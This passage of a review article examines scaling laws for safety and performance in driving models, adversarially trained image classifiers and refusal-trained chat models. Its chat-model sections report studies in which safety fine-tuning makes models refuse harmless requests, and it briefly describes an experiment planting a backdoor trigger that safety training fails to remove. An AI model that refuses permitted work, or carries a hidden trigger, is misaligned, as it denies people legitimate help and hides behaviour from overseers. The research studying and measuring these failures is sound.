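| 0.30 | Jeon and colleagues, collisions with reinforcement learning | about 10 times | about 5 million times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take their exponent, just under 0.1, from language models and attribute it to the Chinchilla law. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who formulated that law, found an exponent of 0.28 for data after subtracting the floor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's value matches the earlier fit by Kaplan and colleagues, which had no floor.

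Neither exponent should be assumed to apply to collisions. A language model's loss includes the unpredictability of text, so no amount of data could reduce it a hundredfold. Imitation loss has a similar component, since nobody can predict which of two safe lanes a driver will choose. A wrong guess there harms no one, so the loss can stay high while collisions become rare. Still, an exponent of 0.1 is not unreasonable for collisions, since Li and colleagues' six models had exponents between 0.06 and 0.15 over the full range of data.

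The article also uses a simplified model of driving to derive slow learning from the rarity of dangerous situations. The model has one common situation with two equally correct responses and many rare situations with one correct response each. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its weights slightly after each example.

Suppose a rare situation has probability p. In T training steps it appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the relevant weights in the same direction. The common situation pushes them in random directions, because the recorded driver sometimes chose one response and sometimes the other. These random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. For the rare situation's total push to exceed this, T must be at least about 1/(d·p²), so a situation that is ten times rarer takes a hundred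 times as many steps.

The next step is to add up all the rare situations. If the i-th most common one has a probability proportional to i^(−β), reducing the total probability of unlearned situations to ε takes a number of steps proportional to

ε^(−2β/(β−1))

This means error falls with an exponent of 0.25 when β = 2 and 0.1 when β = 1.25, where very rare situations make up a larger share of the total.

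The algebra is correct, but the article includes no measurement of β for real driving, so it cannot establish that the exponent is 0.1. The derivation also applies to only one training method, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the limit information-theoretic. In their model, a simple lookup table would learn each rare situation after seeing it once, so it would need about 1/p examples instead of 1/(d·p²). With β = 1.25, the exponent would then be 0.2, and a hundredfold reduction would take 10^10 times the data, which is still impractical for a company that only records ordinary driving. Their more modest conclusion, that collecting more data indiscriminately has diminishing returns, is much better supported than the figure of 10^20.

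### Whether other kinds of data change the exponent

Instead of waiting for rare situations to occur, developers can search for them in recordings, create them in a simulator or let the car learn from its own simulated mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether adding examples of two types of lane-change and merging maneuver would improve a model that handled them badly. They kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but raised the number of examples of one type from 643 to 2,569, and the model's displacement error on that type fell by about a quarter. For the other type, raising the number from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the error by a third.

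These changes correspond to exponents of 0.20 and 0.27, not far above the 0.188 for the full data set. Targeting mainly reduces how much data developers must collect to get useful examples. Quadrupling the number of examples of the rarer type took about 1,900 selected demonstrations, while indiscriminate collection would have taken about 6 million more. But developers can only target dangers they already know about, and this experiment did not measure collisions.

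Simulation can produce situations that never occurred. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept about 100,000 real scenes and added up to 237,000 simulated ones in which the car had strayed from the human driver's path. A single-path planner's score peaked at equal numbers of simulated and real scenes, then declined. A diffusion planner's score kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The paper fitted a parabola to the scores, so there is no exponent to compare with the others.

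Their combined score again does not show changes in the trade-off. For a third planner, which rates candidate paths, simulated data raised the progress score on difficult real scenes from 57 to 76 but lowered the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 99.3 to 97.6, so the planner made more progress but was less safe. On simulated follow-up scenes, the trade-off itself improved, as progress rose from 56 to 80 and collision avoidance from 92.8 to 94.3.

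The best evidence for a larger exponent comes from reinforcement learning, because Jeon and colleagues measured collisions directly and compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the same kind of scenes. Their model still collided in 2.3% of nine-second scenes. Cutting that rate a hundredfold would take about 5 million times as many scenes at an exponent of 0.30, or about 60,000 times as many if the steeper slope over the last tenfold increase in data continued. Even after that reduction, the car would collide about once every 11 hours of driving.

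## Image classifiers under attack: when more data cannot remove the trade-off

An image classifier may face an attacker who searches for its mistakes, whereas a self-driving car meets rare dangers by chance. An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier mislabel it, often by a change too small for people to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters training images in this way and trains the classifier to label them correctly. In this section, performance means clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Safety means robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly after the worst small change an attacker can make. The violation rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

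Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in the standard test the attacker may change each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers cannot try every possible change, so they run a set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. As with attacks on language models, a better attack might find more failures. Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that few cases lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, but that assumption gives little protection when an attacker can push cases across the boundary.

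*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The ordinary classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 0.8%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%. Whether more data can recover the lost clean accuracy depends on why adversarial training lowers it.

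### A model in which data closes the gap

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analyse a simple model with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ + noise

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, and the noise in each number is normal with standard deviation σ. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses that example as its estimate of θ and classifies a new input by checking whether it points the same way. This works because the d numbers together predict the label reliably, even though each one is only weak evidence.

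Small changes by an attacker add up too. The classifier scores an input by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results, which gives a total of about d in favour of the correct class. If the attacker can change every number by ε, they can lower the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After averaging n examples, each weight still contains noise of about σ/√n, so the attacker can remove about ε · d · σ/√n. To keep this below d, the learner needs more than about ε²σ² examples. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), this comes to

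n ≈ constant · ε² · √d

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy, for ε up to 1/4. They also prove that with far fewer examples, when n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning method has a robust error of almost 50%. Every entry in the best estimate of θ is then smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, leaving the learner unable to tell the classes apart.

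For example, when d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4.8, a classifier trained on one example has a clean error of about 1%. If an attacker can change each input number by up to 0.25, the same classifier's robust error is about 48%. Averaging five training examples lowers the robust error to below 1%.

Robust learning therefore takes five times as much data here, and the multiple grows with √d. This explains why robustness to an attacker takes more data, but not how much more it takes for real photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and researchers have since trained on hundreds of millions of generated images without getting near 99% accuracy.

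The model assumes that some rule is both accurate and robust. That rule is θ itself, because the signal is stronger than the attack, so the floor is zero. The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the inputs. In a second model, every input number is +1 or −1, so rounding each number undoes any attack smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

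### A model in which no amount of data helps

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a case where the best clean classifier and the best robust classifier are different rules. The label y is again +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- A further d weak features are normally distributed with mean η · y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

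Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.06. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature alone is barely better than guessing, but their average is almost always on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses the average has nearly 100% clean accuracy.

Now let the attacker change every feature by 2η, or 0.12. This barely affects the strong feature, but it moves the mean of the weak features from 0.06 to −0.06, so they now point to the wrong class as reliably as they pointed to the right one. The theorem states that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

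robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

The reason is that some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class. Take a positive case whose strong feature is correct and whose weak features the attacker has reversed. It looks like a clean negative case whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer. Such conflicts make up 95% of attacked cases but only 5% of clean ones, so each percentage point of clean accuracy given up buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

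| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

This is a complete safety-performance frontier for unlimited data. In the notation of the first section, the shortfall in clean accuracy at a violation rate v of 5% or more is at least

c(v) = (1 − v) · (1 − p) / p

At a violation rate of 24%, for example, the floor is 4%. A classifier that chooses at random between the strong feature and the average of the weak ones comes very close to this floor.

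The result assumes that even the most reliable feature the attacker cannot change is sometimes wrong, and that the attacker can reverse all the others. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues against treating the results of such an attack as proper adversarial examples, because they do not meet the paper's definition. After the attack, the input may be more typical of the other class, so it is debatable whether the original label is still correct.

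Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the construction does not fit photographs, because if people cannot see the changes, they classify the images both accurately and robustly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also concludes that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic, because test images from different classes are rarely close together. However, this separation does not show that people would still recognise an image after the worst allowed change.

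### When more data first makes things worse

Even if the gap in clean accuracy eventually closes, it may widen first. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of the Gaussian model that measures clean performance with a linear loss instead of accuracy. If the attack is weaker than the signal in each feature, the gap between the robust and the ordinary classifier first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If the attack is stronger, the gap keeps growing towards a limit.

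A single feature is enough to show why. Adversarial training should use the feature only if its average in the training data is larger than the attack. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the chance that the robust classifier uses the feature is:

| Training examples | Attack of 0.9 | Attack of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 6% |

An ordinary classifier starts relying on the feature after a few examples, so at first its clean performance is better than the robust classifier's. If the robust classifier has to withstand only the weaker attack, it catches up as the data grows. If it has to withstand the stronger attack, more data gives better evidence that the attacker could reverse the feature, so the classifier stops using it and its clean performance falls.

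*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) reports a third pattern for attacks slightly weaker than the signal, in which more data helps, then hurts, then helps again. This pattern seems to come from a mathematical error. Chen and colleagues' formula for the limiting gap implies that the robust classifier treats a feature it cannot rely on as evidence for the wrong class. Ignoring the feature would give a lower worst-case loss, so the training method they define would ignore it. With this correction, more data always improves clean performance in the linear model when the attack is weaker than the signal. The correction does not change the finding that more data eventually hurts when the attack is stronger, which Min and colleagues also prove in a second model where performance is measured by classification errors.

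Experiments are consistent with a gap that first widens and then narrows as training data grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with small MNIST training sets and reduced it with larger ones. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as they added labelled images.

Raghunathan and colleagues also show how adding correct examples can increase error. Suppose two inputs have true weights of 1 and 0, and a learner with no data sets both weights to 0. An added example then constrains the weights to sum to 1. If the learner is biased toward small weights, it sets both to ½, which improves the first weight but worsens the second. Error on ordinary cases rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first. The altered images used in adversarial training can have the same effect when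 the rest of the data is too sparse to correct it.

Their remedy is robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images and adversarial training then uses these along with the original labelled images. They prove that this removes the trade-off in a noiseless linear model with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. But the same images also raised an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy, from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of training only narrowed from 7.9 to 4.6 points.

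### Scaling up to hundreds of millions of images

In the main scaling study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators whose quality, measured by FID, ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. An FID of 0 would mean that the generated images matched the real ones statistically.

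They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with two terms adjusted for image quality:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. With an exponent of 0.23, using ten times as many images removes about 41% of the part of the loss that data can reduce. Lower-quality images raise the minimum loss E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their lower quality.

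A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

In one formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, unlimited parameters and unlimited perfect images bring the loss down to 0.48, and robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, accuracy levels off at about 84%. The 90% figure is less certain because it requires extrapolating to an image quality that no generator had reached. Another of their formulas has a minimum loss of 0.52, which puts the limit at about 87% instead.

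The formula extrapolated well over a modest range. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct. The published constants predict that its robust accuracy would be about 73.5% against the attack used in the fit, equivalent to about 72.5% against the slightly stronger AutoAttack. Its measured robust accuracy was 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. This is still far from the ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 computing operations, hundreds of millions of times more than this network used.

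The loss combines clean and attacked performance with a fixed weight, so the 90% ceiling applies only at that weight. The combined scores in earlier sections have the same weakness.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%, and none of the models was newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. The gain of 1.6 points fits the slow growth predicted by the formula, which would require about twice the parameters and twice the images for a gain of that size. This gain does not test the ceiling, because a curve that levelled off at 80% could look much the same at 75% as one that levelled off at 100%.

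Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### How the definition of the attack sets the floor

To find out whether the ceiling comes from the task itself, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would also recognise the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. In some images, the attack had turned a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another.

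The match with the predicted ceiling of 90% is striking but may be partly luck. The people misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against one designed to fool them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks are still far less robust than human vision. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in only about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust,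 but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than natural images. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the networks rather than from unreadable images.

Both can be true, because people can recognise some of the attacked images but not others. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human level from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network and the data are the same, so the estimated limit rose six points only because of which attacks were counted.

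The trade-off also depends on how the attack is defined. Bunzel's review includes 20 CIFAR-10 models tested against a weaker attack, which limits the combined size of all the changes instead of the change to each pixel value. These models lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of similar design, less than half the loss for models tested against the standard attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averages results over random changes, masks and image corruptions, most of which do not search for a particular model's weaknesses. The success rate of these attacks fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. The result also gives no reason to expect the same improvement against an attacker who searches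 for the worst change.

In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, the floor can depend sharply on the attack's strength. With the numbers used above, an attacker who can change each feature by 0.03 can reduce the mean of the weak features to 0.03. A classifier that averages them then has a robust accuracy of 99.9% and a clean accuracy of nearly 100%, so there is almost no trade-off. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.12, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A data-scaling law fitted to results from the first attack would correctly have a floor near zero, but it could not predict the trade-off under the second.

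## Refusal training in chat models: harmful answers against needless refusals

The choice of training examples influences chat models in a similar way to the definition of the attack for image classifiers, which largely sets the floor. Developers teach a chat model what to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses. Most pairs are ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the rest are safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal or a warning. Adding safety examples can therefore change the size of the training set, the share of safety examples in it, and the kinds of request and refusal it contains.

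### What researchers measure

As in the earlier example of a chatbot with a filter, harmful answers count towards the violation rate and needless refusals lower performance. Researchers need to measure both because, as *PsychoSafe* (2026) points out, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score when tested only on harmful requests.

Most of the studies below measure needless refusals with XSTest. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the test as 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind and added 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer everything.

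Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports needless refusals on only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, even when the model is trained on all the available safety data, but on far more of a set of borderline prompts. Because ordinary prompts so rarely trigger needless refusals, a general helpfulness score, which rates answers to ordinary requests, can stay flat while needless refusals rise.

Refusal counts are also a poor measure of how often models give harmful answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models complied with unsafe requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some responses that were not refusals were still safe.

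### The first dose experiments

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness, as scored by another model, began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000, less than 5% of the training mix.

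With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The helpfulness score, which is the model's win rate against a reference model, did not reflect these refusals. It was 30.2% without safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, and these differences are within the margin of error. Training on questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions than training on the same requests written as instructions.

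Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, used one model to write attacks and trained a second, 65-billion-parameter model on its own best responses to them. Over four rounds, the violation rate fell from 31.4% to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and finally 4.8%. The model used to measure these rates had also selected the training data, which probably exaggerates the improvement. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

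The rounds do not isolate the effect of quantity, because each one used newly written attacks. In a separate experiment, Ge and colleagues varied the amount of data by raising or lowering the safety and helpfulness scores required to include an example. Neither safety nor helpfulness improved steadily with the number of examples, since a lower threshold admits more examples but also worse ones. Ge and colleagues did not measure needless refusals separately.

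Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, varied the share of safety data while training Llama-3.1-8B to reason about a request's risks before answering. They found a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but every data mix improved on the original model in both. With roughly equal shares and just under 20,000 examples, the score for resisting attacks rose from 0.41 to 0.65 and the helpfulness win rate from 25.6% to 31.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 examples without reasoning raised the resistance score only to 0.47 and cut the win rate to 9.2%. Training on reasoned examples apparently made better combinations of safety and helpfulness possible, and the share of safety data then determined which combination the model reached. This comparison also leaves out needless refusals, because Zhang and colleagues used XSTest only to count refusals of harmful requests.

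### A worked example with three kinds of refusal

Of the experiments that vary the amount of safety data, *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is the most useful for this question. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on general instructions plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples, and measured harmful answers and needless refusals each time. They also wrote three versions of each safety response: a bare refusal, an explanation of the danger with no refusal or apology, and a refusal followed by the explanation.

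The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with each measure averaged over two test sets. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmful requests answered and the second is the share of harmless requests refused.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Reason only | Refusal and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.5% / 54% | 4% / 34.5% | 2% / 60% |
| 512 | 0% / 68% | 3% / 28.5% | 1% / 63% |
| 1,024 | 0.5% / 75% | 2% / 32.5% | 1% / 64% |
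| 2,048 | 0.5% / 82% | 1% / 34% | 0.5% / 66% |

Plotting these pairs with needless refusals on the horizontal axis and harmful answers on the vertical axis puts the best systems at the bottom left. With bare refusals, the first doubling of the data moves the model down and to the right along a frontier. The next two doublings move it further right but not down. The model refuses more harmless requests and is no safer, so it is no longer on that frontier. With refusals and reasons together, the points move slowly down and to the right.

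With reasons only, harmful answers fell from 4% at the first point to 1% at the last, and needless refusals hardly changed, which looks like a move to a better frontier. But the other models did not show the same pattern with the same kind of data. Mistral-7B moved along a frontier, as its harmful answers fell from 5% to 2.5% and its needless refusals rose from 24% to 33.5%. Gemma-2-9B got worse on both, with harmful answers rising from 1.5% to 2% and needless refusals from 31.5% to 40.5%. Kim and Kim report a single value for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

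The kind of response used in training had a much larger and more consistent effect than the amount of data. With 2,048 examples, Llama needlessly refused 34% of harmless requests after training on reasons for refusing and 82% after training on bare refusals, while the rates of harmful answers differed by half a percentage point. With 256 examples, rewriting the reasons to name the specific action requested cut needless refusals from 34.5% to 24%, while harmful answers rose only from 4% to 4.5%.

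Kim and Kim think stock refusals teach a model to react to individual words. To test this, they included the refusal statement in training examples for only one keyword at a time. When that keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share stayed between 88% and 90% when the statement accompanied a different keyword.

A larger model also benefited more from reasons than from bare refusals. With 256 reason-only examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 1.5% of harmful requests and refused 28.5% of harmless ones, better than the smaller model on both measures. With bare refusals, it answered no harmful requests but refused 60% of harmless ones, up from 54%.

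The grader counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, which partly explains the high rates of needless refusal. Violation rates are low partly because the harmful requests were direct. On four harder test sets that include disguised requests, the Llama models trained on 256 examples gave harmful answers 20% to 25% of the time. More data might still improve safety on those tests, but the dose experiment did not include them.

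### Adding reasons and harmless look-alikes

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) varied the mix in finer steps, raising the share of safety examples that contained reasoning from 0% to 100%, ten points at a time, and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on each mix. As this share rose, needless refusals fell consistently, while safety and general performance did not change. The frontier therefore moved in a way that the number of safety examples could not have predicted.

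Another approach is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with helpful answers. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that training on such requests with structured reasoning reduced needless refusals, while safety stayed the same or improved slightly.

Refusal training without harmless prompts can greatly increase needless refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using about 40,000 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The share of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

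We can estimate whether the training moved the frontier by treating the chat model as a filter with a threshold and applying the normal model from the section on probes. If the original model's threshold had been lowered until it refused 74% of the harmless prompts, it would have answered about 0.04% of the harmful ones. The trained model answered 0.14%, so the training appears to have made it more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The estimate is crude because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different tests.

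López-Ávila and colleagues then added pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Adding the pairs probably improved the frontier, although the raw figures alone could reflect a move along it, since one rate improved and the other got worse. Under the normal model, raising the threshold enough to refuse only 4.16% of harmless requests would have cut refusals of harmful ones to 54%.

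Training can make a model safer without adding refusals at one stage, then make it safer but more prone to needless refusals at later ones. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes work on an open NVIDIA model by Scale AI, which sells training data. The first stage used dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts and cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages cut it to 15.3, but the score for needless refusals rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

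### Why the amount of data predicts so little

Training sets of very different sizes can produce similar levels of safety. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) started with 40,000 safety examples and compared ways of selecting the most useful ones. The paper's own method needed 700 examples to roughly match the safety of the full set, while selection by a language model needed 5,616 and selection by fixed rules needed 21,566. A scaling law based only on the number of examples would have to predict the same safety for 700 examples as for 40,000.

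Extra examples also add little when they resemble those already in the mix. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a quarter to a half of the available attack examples usually worked as well as all of them, with no systematic rise in needless refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found diminishing safety gains from larger samples and a noticeable rise in needless refusals. In *DataRx* (2026), a few examples from one safety data set sharply reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to the few kinds of risk those examples covered.

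Canale's experiment shows why coverage matters, in an extreme case. He planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. Safety training removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples when they included the trigger, but when they did not, the backdoor remained at four of the five sizes.

The order of training also matters, because later fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), users fine-tuned a safety-trained model on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples. As their data grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 16% to 63%. A law based only on the developer's safety data would not account for this increase.

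*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 chat models and found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful answers (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and answered 0.3% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 41% and answered 12%. A trade-off can still hold within a single model, but these results suggest that the models are on different frontiers, so a developer cannot infer one rate from the other.

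### Whether a law exists for a fixed mix

A law could still hold for one particular mix. Canale's laws describe the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target, and he counts safety data as one measure of that effort. He treats each exponent as a property of one combination of risk, method and test. On this view, studies with different mixes get conflicting results because they measure different curves.

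Kim and Kim's results for bare refusals allow a small extrapolation test of this idea. With 256, 512 and 1,024 safety examples, Llama answered 46%, 32% and 25% of the harmless requests. A power law fitted to these points has an exponent of 0.44 and predicts 18% at 2,048 examples, which is what Kim and Kim measured. For Mistral, the same procedure gives an exponent of 0.13 and predicts 41%, compared with a measured 43%. For Gemma, it gives 0.17 and predicts 35%, compared with 39%.

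Only the Llama forecast clearly beats assuming no change from 1,024 examples, which would give 25% for Llama, 46% for Mistral and 42% for Gemma. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, is unsuitable for the test because its published results for 1,024 bare refusals are identical to Llama's in all seven columns, probably through a copying error. The forecasts cover only one doubling of the data. They also predict only how fast performance gets worse, because the violation rates were already too close to zero to fit a curve.

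The mix of data may have changed even in this experiment. If the number of general instructions stayed at 1,024 throughout, the share of safety examples rose from 20% to 67% as their number grew. A clean test would increase both kinds of data in proportion, and a second test would vary the share while keeping the total fixed.

Canale acknowledges that no established law of this kind exists for alignment. His reanalysis of published experiments on text classifiers found that the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. But the training procedure in those experiments varied with model size, and the classifiers do not hold conversations. A chat model that refuses everything would also meet a target based only on violations. Canale proposes measuring lost capability too, but the flat helpfulness scores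 in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment show that a general test can miss needless refusals.

Fitting a law for the frontier would require measuring violations and needless refusals for many training data mixes at several model sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plots the two against each other for different mixes in models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller models needed a higher share of safety data to be about as safe as the larger ones, so a mix that suits one size may give a different balance of violations and needless refusals at another.

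## What a fitted curve can and cannot establish about safety

Researchers who measure safety at several amounts of data often don't fit a formula to the results, as in most of the refusal studies. When they do, the formula usually describes something other than a violation rate. The table lists what each study measured and how well a fit to smaller scales predicted results at a larger one.

| Study | Quantity on the curve | Formula | Prediction for a larger scale |
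|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, robot | Reward minus collisions in decibels | None | No test |
| Wu and Wei, probes | 1 − AUROC | Saturating curve with a floor | Ten times the labels: 52% within 0.02 for the all-layer probe |
| Naumann and colleagues, driving | Displacement error | Power law with a floor | Up to four times the hours: data needs about 40% too low |
| Jeon and colleagues, driving | Collision rate | None | No test |
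| Bartoldson and colleagues, images | Combined loss on clean and attacked images | Power laws with a floor | Five times the images: robust accuracy about one point too low |
| Kim and Kim, refusals | Harmless requests answered | Power law, fitted to their published results | Twice the examples: 0 to 4 points too low |

A law for the frontier has to predict the violation rate at a fixed level of performance, and none of these tests did that.

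### Fitting a curve step by step

The developer should first choose a measure, before seeing any results, because otherwise they may pick whichever one gives the smoothest line. For the chatbot with a filter, a suitable measure is the share of harmful requests that get through when the filter lets through 95% of harmless ones. The developer resets the filter's threshold for each amount of data to keep that 95% fixed, so a fall in the share of harmful requests that get through cannot come from blocking more harmless ones.

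The amounts of data should span several factors of ten and exclude those so small that the system performs no better than chance. The developer should also list the candidate formulas in advance, such as a pure power law, a power law with a floor, and a saturating curve like Wu and Wei's. A formula with more constants nearly always fits the existing points better. One with three constants can often pass exactly through three points, so a perfect fit to three points is no evidence for the formula.

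Points with more failures should carry more weight, because the sampling variance of a low failure rate on a logarithmic scale is roughly one divided by the number of failures. A point with 32 failures should therefore count about three times as much as a point with 10, but ordinary least squares on the logarithms weights them equally. A better method is to fit by binomial likelihood, choosing the constants that make the observed counts most probable.

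Each dataset size also needs several training runs with different random seeds. Testing one trained system more thoroughly gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate, but doesn't show how much that rate varies between runs.

Finally, the developer leaves out the largest scale, fits each formula to the rest and compares its prediction with the measurement there. The prediction should be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes after the last fitted point.

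### Three points and a floor

Suppose a developer tests a filter 400 times at each of three amounts of data and finds 32, 18 and 10 failures. These are failure rates of 8.0%, 4.5% and 2.5%. A pure power law fits them almost perfectly:

failure rate = 8.0% · (n/1,000)^(−0.25)

A curve with a floor of 1.5% fits them nearly as well:

failure rate = 6.5% · (n/1,000)^(−0.336) + 1.5%

The last column below shows how many trials are needed at each amount of data to tell the two curves apart, with a 5% risk of detecting a floor when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

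| Examples | Observed | Pure power law | With a 1.5% floor | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
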